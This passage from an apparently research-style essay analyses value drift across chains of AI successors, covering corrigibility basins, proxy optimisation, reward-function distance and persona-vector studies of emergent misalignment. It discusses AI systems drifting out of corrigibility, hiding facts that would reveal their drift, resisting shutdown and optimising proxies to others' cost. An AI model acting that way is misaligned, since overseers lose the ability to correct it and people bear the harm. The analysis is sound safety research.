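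Anchoring to A preserves A's faults. If A was already some distance from what its developers wanted, a stronger pull toward A reduces the scatter around it but not that distance. An anchor can also become wrong because the right values change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using a model of people and their personal AI assistants. The model concerns users' values and has no AI successors, but its mathematics is close to that of an anchor.

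Each simulated user has a point in a 60-dimensional value space. The values that best fit the user's society move through the same space by a random walk, with occasional large shocks in some runs. The user learns from society and moves towards those values. The assistant keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user towards it. For a society that moves at a steady speed v, Tomašev and colleagues derive the distance by which the user ends up lagging behind:

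v(α + λ)/(λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its average, and w is the speed at which the user learns. With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings, the user lags 40 time steps behind society, compared with 20 without an assistant. After a large shock, simulated users whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed far from the new optimum. They also prove that a stronger fixed pull always increases the error in the steady case. That result assumes that society's position is the correct one, so someone who thinks society is drifting into error would consider the lag a benefit.

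Their running average is also an example of a moving anchor. Without the influence of society and other people, leaving only random changes in the user and the assistant's pull, the update rules still produce a random walk, with its steps shortened by a factor of λ/(λ + α). The default settings halve the steps. A laboratory that compared each new model with an average of its recent models would also slow the walk without stopping it, because the average eventually follows the models.

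### Exact copies

The argument also depends on copying being inexact, but digital files can be copied exactly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (here meaning AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Their case rests partly on digital error correction. In its simplest form, a computer stores several copies of each bit and takes the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies, so even very long storage is practical. Similar methods protect computation by running each part of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most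 common result.

These methods assume that the data are discrete and that errors in different places are independent. Because the data are discrete, a damaged bit has to be a 0 or a 1 and the computer can restore it exactly, whereas a slightly displaced point in a continuous value space looks like any other point. Spreading the data across distant sites protects against events that damage many bits at once, such as an earthquake at a data centre.

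All this protects A's file, but it doesn't make B a copy of A. Finnveden and colleagues say that error correction gives no protection against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data", and training a successor is processing of that kind. B may still be less patient than A even if every bit is exactly what the training procedure prescribes. They see a similar risk within a single system that keeps learning. New knowledge could shift its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, and goals that refer to concepts could shift when the concepts do.

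They answer that an organisation that wanted to prevent drift could frequently reset its systems to a well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original and ask them to judge. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders to see if they still agreed, or have many systems vote, which removes independent errors. Given these options, they think it more likely than not that such an organisation could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

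In the partial-correction model, the stored original, A, is an anchor that can answer questions. This improves on a fixed list of tests because A might detect that D had become impatient even if no developer had thought to ask about patience. The free dimensions are those where A can't detect a change or nobody shows A the relevant behaviour.

Voting reduces errors less effectively in successors than in stored bits. If a laboratory trained nine successors independently and averaged their judgements, each step of the random walk would be a third as long as with one successor, but the walk would continue. If the nine errors had a correlation of 0.2 because the successors learned from the same data, each step would be a little over half as long, and adding more successors could never reduce it below about 45% of the single-successor length.

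This approach is hardest to apply when the successor has a new design. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that when older systems test an entirely new one, it should be only slightly more capable than its testers, and several of them should check its decisions. They point out that some inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognise, so a system could behave well in every test and badly on those inputs. They suggest supervising a system that meets such an input, or inspecting its internal computations. They also note that an organisation could avoid the problem by never improving its AI.

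That last option fits their aim of showing that stability is possible for an organisation with no serious rivals. They note that a group might accept an AI that mostly shared its values if that AI never had to make another imperfect handover. Because this kind of lock-in ends the sequence of handovers, it gives little reassurance about laboratories that keep building new models under competition.

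### Systems that want correction

The most general reply to the argument is that AI systems might supply the restoring force themselves. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed and remain in control. The system he has in mind acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. These include being able to correct the system, so it lets the overseer switch it off.

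Christiano grants that most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's values, the distortion persists, and it may grow as later agents also fail to pass their values on correctly. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It doesn't need to know those preferences exactly, because even an agent with a rough idea of them can tell that the overseer would want that idea improved. Many nearby starting points should therefore lead to the same place, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares a series of AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

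If he is right, there is a pull in every direction, monitored or not, and the result about weak pulls applies. But the pull exists only while the system stays corrigible, and corrigibility is itself a feature of the system's values that handoffs can change.

Suppose the model is extended to give corrigibility its own dimension, with a pull of c = 0.1 that disappears once the displacement passes some limit. While the pull lasts, the scatter settles at 2.3s. With Gaussian errors, the system will eventually pass any limit. This takes roughly 70 handoffs on average if the limit is twice that scatter, about 800 if it is three times, and about two million if it is five times. A basin that is wide compared with the errors could therefore protect any realistic series of handoffs without being permanent.

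If corrigibility can fail in a thousand independent ways, each with a limit at five times the scatter, the average wait for a failure falls from two million handoffs to about two thousand. Some alignment researchers doubt the basin for this reason, because a system would have to notice every kind of change, including changes that weaken its ability or its wish to notice. One of them imagines an assistant that learns how much its overseer loves a friend, comes to care about the friend too, and decides to obey the overseer except where the friend might get hurt. The assistant is then no longer corrigible, though none of these steps looks like a fault to it.

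Defenders reply that the thousand ways a system could drift aren't independent, because one motive, the wish to do what the overseer wants, would oppose all of them. They add that learning tends to change a system along relatively few directions. Both replies seem reasonable for changes the system can detect, but neither helps much if the motive itself changes.

Christiano makes some of these concessions himself. He calls the ravine a simplification and accepts that some small changes would throw a system out of the basin. He sees the task as designing systems whose likely successors stay within the part of the space that resembles a ravine. He also says that corrigibility is fragile when a system adopts it only as a means to its own long-term goals, because a slight difference in values would then make the system and its overseer adversaries. Learned corrigibility can also fail on unfamiliar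 inputs, like anything else a system learns.

Several replies to Christiano concern the point the values return to. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, observes that overseers may be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or make innocent mistakes about new technologies. A corrigible AI would move towards these distorted values. Concluding that the result is safe requires assuming another basin, around the values people would hold without such mistakes. But if that basin exists, it would also help AI systems that aim at human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage over them.

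In a comment on Dai's post, one reader guesses that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and thick along others. The reader adds that each generation would need to aim at a common target, what people would value after more careful thought, because building from the current best guess each time amounts to a random walk. The common target stays fixed, while the best guess can shift with each generation. If AI systems influence their overseers, as the assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' model do, an AI that faithfully follows its overseer is also following a target that it helps to move.

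*The limits of corrigibility* argues that, except in simple cases, an AI must work out human values before it can be strongly corrigible, and that this need grows as its decisions become more powerful and long-lasting. For example, an AI that manages a large project can't report everything to its overseer, so it has to judge which facts the overseer would care about. If its values have drifted along some dimension, it may leave out the facts that would reveal the drift.

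*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it would have reasons to interfere with this process. On this reading, a corrigible system permits correction, but the engineers still have to do the correcting. They can fix only what their tests reveal, so the dimensions they don't test remain as free to drift as before.

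The same distinction applies to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a more formal proposal for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels without losing performance. If it works, developers can keep correcting the monitored dimensions however capable their systems become. But Christiano's basin depends on a system that looks for its own errors, and a system that accepts correction won't necessarily do that.

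Hardly any evidence exists yet on how strong such a pull would be. Max Harms, who proposes that developers make corrigibility a system's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work has followed from his proposal: no benchmarks, no training runs and no papers that test it.

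## When distance from the original values becomes harm

Suppose nothing pulls the free dimensions back, and after thirty handoffs a model's values are several steps away from A's. That distance alone doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about reward functions, which are one way to represent what a system values, by giving each outcome a number. Two reward functions can be far apart and still rank all policies (ways of behaving) in the same order, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying all of a system's rewards by 1,000 moves its reward function a long way but doesn't change its choices. If two systems' rewards depend only on honesty, one with a weight of 0.001 and the other with a weight of −0.001, their reward functions are almost identical, but the first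 pursues honesty and the second avoids it.

Whether a small distance between reward functions implies little harm depends on how one measures distance. Rescaling the functions before comparing them gives a more useful measure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses one that runs from 0, when two functions rank policies in nearly the same order, to 1, when the orders are nearly opposite. This distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, which is the most value that people could lose because a system optimised the wrong function. For another measure, called EPIC, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves that the loss from following the wrong function's best policy tends to zero as the distance does, but *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC fails to limit the kind of regret that usually matters in practice.

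### Three ways of scoring a distance

The mildest possibility is that harm grows smoothly. If A's values were ideal, loss would be at its minimum there and would grow roughly with the square of the distance nearby. The mean squared distance of a free walk grows in proportion to the number of handoffs, so the expected loss would too. Thirty handoffs would cause about thirty times the expected loss of one, and no single handoff would be disastrous. If A's values were already somewhat wrong, some random errors would improve them, partly offsetting the errors that made them worse.

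Harm could instead be absent up to some distance and severe beyond it. A walk with steps of length s typically passes a limit at distance T after about (T/s)² handoffs, so halving the error at each handoff would make the safe period four times as long. Something like this limit exists in the weights of language models, the numbers that training adjusts. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) shifted the weights of open-source models in random directions, measured how safe the shifted models were, and called the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that random changes inside the basin leave safety intact, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) carries the weights outside it. Weights aren't values, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the direction of a change matters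 as well as its size.

Overall value may also depend on the product of individual values rather than their average. If a successor keeps 90% of each of ten values, the average is 90% but the product is 35%. With thirty values, the product is 4%. If the successor instead keeps nine of ten values perfectly and loses the tenth entirely, the average is still 90% but the product is zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue for judging humanity's long-term future by something like a product of its scores on different dimensions. They call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they think few futures qualify, even among those that score well on average. They imagine a rich and peaceful society of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything they want. Such a society could still lose most of the achievable value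 by treating digital minds badly or by acting on a mistaken theory of wellbeing, and its members might not notice. Because the comparison is with the best feasible future, a low product may mean missed potential rather than catastrophe, and a future that scored 35% could still be wonderful.

Whether many small errors lower a product more than one large error depends on how each factor falls with displacement. Suppose that a given distance, all in one dimension, reduces that dimension's factor to 70%. If each factor falls in proportion to its displacement, spreading the same distance evenly over ten dimensions reduces the product to 37%, and over a hundred dimensions to 5%. If each factor falls with the square of its displacement, as it would near a smooth maximum, the product is about 74% in both cases. Multiplication therefore makes high dimension dangerous if even small errors noticeably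 lower a factor, or if each added dimension adds its own error.

A narrow target can be easy to hit if somebody aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those shapes. For a chain of models, this is reassuring about the monitored dimensions, because developers aim at a target there.

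### How high dimension dilutes drift

High dimension can also make drift safer. Suppose the values have moved a distance R in a random direction in d dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the d components add up to R². No direction is special, so each squared component averages R²/d, and the typical movement along any one fixed direction is

R/√d

In a hundred dimensions, a displacement of length 10 typically moves any given trait by only 1, because almost all the movement is at right angles to that trait. Similarly, almost all reward functions are at a rescaled reward distance of about 0.5 from a given one, which means they are roughly orthogonal to it.

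The following table shows the effect after a hundred handoffs. Each handoff adds a Gaussian error of total length s, spread evenly over all dimensions. A trait becomes dangerous once it is more than 3s from its starting point.

| Dimensions | Typical movement of one trait | Chance that one given trait is dangerous | Chance that at least one trait is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10s | 76% | 76% |
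| 10 | 3.2s | 34% | 98% |
| 100 | 1s | 0.3% | 24% |

If safety depends on one trait, adding dimensions greatly reduces the risk of harm. If it depends on every trait, adding dimensions raises the risk at first because more traits can fail, but by a hundred dimensions each trait moves so little that the extra dimensions reduce the risk.

All of this depends on the total error staying fixed. If each dimension instead has its own error of size s, every trait moves by about 10s after a hundred handoffs. The chance that a given trait is dangerous is then 76%, regardless of the number of dimensions. With ten or more dimensions, at least one trait is almost certainly dangerous.

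The dilution argument therefore depends on two assumptions, that adding dimensions spreads a fixed amount of error more thinly and that the error isn't concentrated in the dangerous directions. Limiting how far a successor's behaviour may diverge from its predecessor's might make the first assumption roughly true. The opposing argument, that more dimensions mean more danger, depends on one of two other assumptions. Either the error per dimension doesn't shrink as dimensions are added, as might happen if a successor learned each value separately, or some form of harm grows as error spreads out.

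### What optimisation does to missing values

Harm depends on what a system does with its values as well as where those values lie in the value space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, where people prefer more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum. The AI optimises a proxy goal that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

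Their opening theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the AI could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can fall below zero. True value then starts at 16. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement and the system raises them equally, true value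 climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, which brings true value down to 14.1. Measurements of real systems show a similar rise and fall. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that stronger optimisation of a proxy reward first improved performance by a more trustworthy standard and then reduced it.

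In the example, true value ends only slightly below its starting point, because the neglected scores can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving an attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake. They need two further conditions to show that losses can grow without limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when returns diminish. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh any gain elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation, since the result depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

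One remedy is to stop the AI from changing the missing attributes at all. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the AI would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and choose the J attributes that matter most, meaning those where extra resources would do the most good. A neglected attribute becomes more important as it falls, so it eventually enters the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value rises at each stage, as long as the AI wastes nothing, moves slowly relative to the updates and faces attributes that still differ in importance. Without the assumption about waste, an AI could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed protection would be to switch it off at once.

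Updating would also help against drift. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, developers corrected the same 90 at every handoff, and the average squared distance reached 620s² after fifty handoffs. If they picked 90 at random each time, the average would level off at about 148s². This requires a test for all 100 dimensions, so it helps developers who lack the time to test everything but doesn't help with traits nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy has the same limit, since somebody has to notice which missing attribute now matters most.

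### From drift to optimisation

A random walk changes how much a model cares about community well-being, and is as likely to raise that concern as to lower it. Optimisation changes community well-being itself, and does so in a consistent direction if the model doesn't care about it. The √d dilution doesn't apply to this change because its direction isn't random.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong goal about outcomes causes catastrophe. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions,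 limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

Drift can produce a wrong goal, which the system then optimises. Suppose the recommender at first gives all four attributes a weight of 1 and chooses the best feasible state, where every score is 5 and the true value is 20. Over many handoffs, its weight on well-being drifts. If the weight falls to 0.5, the state it chooses has a true value of 19.4. If the weight reaches zero, well-being becomes a missing attribute and falls to its minimum, and the true value is 17.3. The theorem about missing attributes then applies, even though the designers originally included every attribute.

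The losses are modest because the scores can't become extreme. In general, if a model values every reachable state within ε of how people value it, the state it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one available. Great harm therefore requires a large error in the model's valuation of at least one reachable state. An error of 0.01 in an attribute's weight changes the valuation by at most 0.1 if the attribute stays between 0 and 10, but by as much as 10,000 if the attribute can fall to minus one million. As a system becomes more capable, it can reach more extreme states, so drift that was harmless in one generation could be harmful in a later one that inherits it unchanged.

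Even a bounded error can be large compared with what a system can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should use an intermediate state only as a route to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. If the agent comes to value the intermediate state slightly for its own sake, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal, it earns a higher average reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

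### When an AI values everything people value

The guarantee above requires agreement about every reachable state, not just most of them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn, and crash if both turn. An agent can agree exactly with people about the three other states and still rate the crash highest. Once it has enough power over the outcome, it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when states vary continuously, any test that samples them, however strict, can miss a goal of this kind. They add that the goal in their proof, which differs sharply from human values around the worst state, isn't a natural one.

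Their attributes framework gives the AI a better start than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Cross and colleagues report that Neth has criticised the earlier model for considering only proxies that leave attributes out. In the new framework, the AI cares about every attribute that people care about, always prefers more of each, and errs only in how it trades them off.

The main theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. It assumes that the attributes are bounded and that both valuations are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For any level of human value below the best available, there is an AI goal of this kind that pushes human value to that level or lower, as the AI's power grows without limit, exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad for people.

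Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. One state on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some agent that values both attributes will choose it. The assumptions do rule out wasted resources, because the agent always ends up on the frontier. It can bring human value to the lowest possible level only if the set of feasible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

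Cross and colleagues prove that harmful trade-offs exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They say that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the goals an AI might end up with. A random walk that starts from human trade-offs is one candidate. It would give extreme trade-offs very little probability after a few handoffs and more as the walk continued, unless a restoring force kept it close to the start. Cross and colleagues themselves suggest limiting how hard systems optimise, for instance by having them choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

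### How closely values have to match

In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe without its values closely matching human ones. He accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", for example by seizing power or resisting shutdown. These refusals filter the system's actions, much as an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest one.

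A concept used to filter options can be less accurate than one used as a goal to maximise. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they recognise most cats well enough. Creating the most cat-like image requires a much closer match to the human concept, because it means searching for the extreme case. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is still safe if the two concepts agree about the dangerous choices it actually faces. Even if it sought the most schmonest action possible, that action need not involve taking over the world.

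Carlsmith is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will have alien drives with catastrophic results. They expect a complicated system to have at least one open-ended preference, so it would always have a use for more resources. They also say that current systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have more options. A concept that matched honesty well enough during training might then often fail to match it.

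Carlsmith answers that one open-ended preference doesn't determine what a system does, since its refusals and the risk of failure may outweigh that preference. He also thinks developers may be able to increase a system's capability where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. But he concedes that a system pursuing long-term goals under instruction may find a harmful plan that its refusals don't quite cover, or may decide that the goal outweighs them. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in superhuman systems, but is more hopeful about systems of intermediate capability.

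The case for filters seems good for a single system with a fixed gap between its concepts and ours. It is weaker for a chain of systems, because the gap can widen at every handoff if each system learns "schmonesty" from the last. Under the threshold rule, a filter that stays safe out to five times the distance lasts about 25 times as many handoffs. That could be more handoffs than anyone will ever make. But a filter's failures show up only in the choices it gets wrong, so if nobody has tested a system on dangerous choices, developers have little idea how close it is to the limit.

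## How many independent dimensions values have

The worked examples so far have assumed a number of dimensions, such as ten or a hundred. For a real system, what matters is the effective dimension, which may be much smaller than the number of values people can name.

### Counting directions instead of names

Suppose a researcher scores many models on honesty, patience and tact, and rescales each trait's scores to a variance of 1. Honesty and patience have a correlation of 0.9, and tact is uncorrelated with both. With *principal component analysis* (PCA), the researcher first finds the direction along which the scores vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The largest component is honesty and patience rising together, with a variance of 1.9. Tact comes next with 1, and honesty rising while patience falls comes last with 0.1. These components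 account for 63%, 33% and 3% of the total variance, so the scores on the three traits vary mostly along two directions.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, summarise such a list of variances with the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one component. The ratio is d if d directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. In the example it is 1.95.

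Other researchers count how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 70%. The two methods can give very different results. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another hundred directions have a variance of 1 each, the participation ratio is about 4, but it takes 41 components to reach 70%. Tests of the four largest components would miss almost half the variance.

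The number of dimensions also depends on what the researcher compares. PCA of a survey shows how people differ, and PCA of the characters a model can play shows how those characters differ. A successor may differ from its predecessor along other dimensions.

### People and countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. Benevolence is near universalism (concern for all people and for nature) because people who hold one tend to hold the other. It is roughly opposite achievement because the two tend to conflict.

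People's values can vary along more than two dimensions even when their correlations form a circle. Suppose the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, and half of each value's variance comes from its position there and half from a source unique to that value. The correlations then follow the circle perfectly, but the plane of the circle accounts for only 60% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 5.

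The best-known two-dimensional map of values, the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), places societies on axes devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom.

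The surveys behind maps of this kind, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, had together covered 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents by July 2020, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). In a factor analysis of ten indicators, the two axes explain over 70% of the variance between countries. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports Inglehart's 1997 finding that two dimensions explained over half of the variance when the analysis used more than twenty variables. The map could therefore leave out nearly 30% of the variance between countries on the ten indicators, and nearly half on a broader set.

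The map leaves out much more about individuals. Each country is a single point, and if that point is an average of 1,000 people, differences between individuals contribute only a thousandth of their variance to it. Two people from the same country may therefore disagree about almost everything in the survey. The axes describe how national averages differ and don't limit the number of ways one person's values can differ from a neighbour's.

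### What language models express

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the response called for judgement. A Claude model then named the values that each response showed, which produced a list of 3,307 values, including filial piety and architectural clarity. The five most common, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly a quarter of all occurrences, but three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. An evaluator who ran 10,000 ordinary conversations would see such a value about four times at most, which is too few to tell whether it had become half as common.

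Huang and colleagues sorted the 3,307 values into 266 groups, then 26, then five. They grouped labels by similarity of meaning, without testing whether the values rise and fall together, so neither 3,307 nor five is an estimate of the effective dimension. For example, their list has separate entries for the autonomy of patients and the autonomy of learners, which are close in meaning, but a successor could come to respect patients' choices more and students' choices less. The sample is also limited to one company's models, and one of those models was the judge.

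In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 33 models 21 prompts that encouraged different values, and treated each of the 693 combinations as a separate test-taker. Using PCA on the scores, they found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These factors are not fully independent, since models that score high on social responsibility also tend to score high on rule-following and rationality and low on risk-taking.

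Five factors may still be too few. On held-out data, Ye and colleagues' system scored 0.68 on a fit index where 1 is perfect and statisticians usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's ten values did worse, at 0.23. Ye and colleagues had also dropped some values to get clearer factors, and much of the variation may come from the prompts instead of the models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) has a larger sample, 106 models and about 31.8 million queries, but it can't settle the number of dimensions because its design fixes ten in advance.

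### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Other researchers study models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. A *persona vector* is the direction in which the activations move when the model takes on a particular character or trait.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 responses and averaged the model's activations over the responses that fitted the role. Explaining 70% of the variance between roles took 4 components in Gemma 2, 8 in Qwen 3 and 19 in Llama 3.3.

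In all three models, the largest component roughly measures how much a role resembles the helpful assistant that the model plays by default. The Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues define as the difference between the default activations and the average over all roles, points in nearly the same direction. They reduced harmful responses by keeping activations along this axis within a normal range, a form of correction that acts on only one dimension.

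The default assistant sits almost at the end of the range of roles on the largest component, and nearer the middle on the next nine. If the roles mark the limits of where a model can go, random errors along the largest component would mostly move it away from the assistant end, so they would not average to zero. Along the other nine, they could move it either way.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 before it was trained as an assistant, and found nearly the same components. Successors that learn from similar text may therefore have similar axes, and developers could perhaps reuse a test across generations. But the components explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations when the models answer ordinary users. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. Some of it could concern values that none of the 275 roles brings out.

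Estimates from other studies range from about 2 to 23. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports participation ratios between 1.85 and 3.74, but it covers only eight persona vectors, which can't span more than eight dimensions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates 15 to 23 dimensions for three models. One of its methods counts the components that stand out from random noise, and the other measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. The second method also works if the points lie on a curved surface.

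*Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats a low number of dimensions as a sign that persona space has a simple structure. That seems reasonable for personas, but it may not apply to drift. Researchers choose recognisable characters, whose traits come in familiar combinations, but errors in training could combine traits in ways that no familiar character does.

Human categories may also describe only part of how a model represents values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares a model's activations for each of Schwartz's ten values when it expresses the value unprompted and when it is instructed to. The parts shared by both cases roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle at the level of four broad domains, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is a perfect match). The parts that differ don't reproduce it, so a test based on the human circle might miss changes in them.

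### Whether retraining moves a model in one direction

Comparing a model before and after retraining comes closer to measuring a handoff. One group of researchers compared 48 to 200 roles in several open models before and after fine-tuning on narrow tasks, which made most of the models misbehave far beyond those tasks. All the roles moved in roughly the same direction, and the average shift accounted for most of the movement. The roles also shifted together in a version that stayed well behaved. The group had only three to five retrained versions per model family, and says that only the Qwen family had enough for statistical significance.

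This result shows that one round of retraining moves all of a model's roles together, which doesn't imply that drift has only one dimension. Each step of a random walk in a thousand dimensions also moves in a single direction, but that direction changes from step to step. The effective dimension of drift is low only if different rounds of retraining move the model along the same few directions. In this comparison, versions with similar weight changes had similar shifts, which suggests that different training would have produced different shifts.

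The direction of drift can depend on the training method as well as the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two methods on Qwen2.5 models. Low-rank adaptation, which restricts the change in the weights to a small number of directions, moved the models about 8 units towards a "misalignment persona" when the training data was insecure code. With secure code, the shift was under half a unit, too small to distinguish from zero. Full fine-tuning, which has no such restriction, moved the models slightly away from that persona with either kind of code.

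The change between methods seems gradual. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that the shift lines up less and less with the persona as the method allows more directions of change. Experiments that use low-rank adaptation may therefore make drift look simpler than it would be if a laboratory trained a successor in full.

Retraining may also change how many dimensions the personas span, although the results conflict. Costa and Vicente gave one Qwen model 1,000 personas and found that the participation ratio in its final layer was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code. They did only one training run per condition, and the effect was small in most other layers. In the comparison of role shifts, the participation ratio rose in every retrained model, including the controls.

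### Why a random walk can look simple

Suppose a researcher scores thirty generations of models on hundreds of traits, runs PCA on the scores and finds that the first component explains 61% of the variance and the first two 76%. The obvious conclusion is that the drift has about two dimensions. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that a random walk gives the same result when it has far more dimensions than steps, even if it has no preferred direction. In a long walk, the share of variance in the kth component is

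6 / (π²k²)

Twelve components explain about 95% of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula by simulating a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

The first component dominates because successive positions aren't independent. Generation 20 is generation 19 plus one error, so neighbouring generations are close together and the two ends of the chain are far apart. A line from the early generations to the late ones captures most of the spread, whichever way the errors pointed. A second chain from the same start would have an equally dominant first component, but in an almost unrelated direction.

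The participation ratio has the same problem. With the shares above, it is 2.5 regardless of how many dimensions the walk has, and a chain of only thirty handoffs gives nearly that figure. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem because they compare roles within one model rather than positions along a path.

The remedy is to run PCA on the steps, meaning the differences between each model and the next. Short chains still give low estimates. Thirty steps can reveal at most thirty directions, and if the errors vary equally along thirty dimensions, the participation ratio of thirty steps is only about 15.

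### The errors that remain after correction

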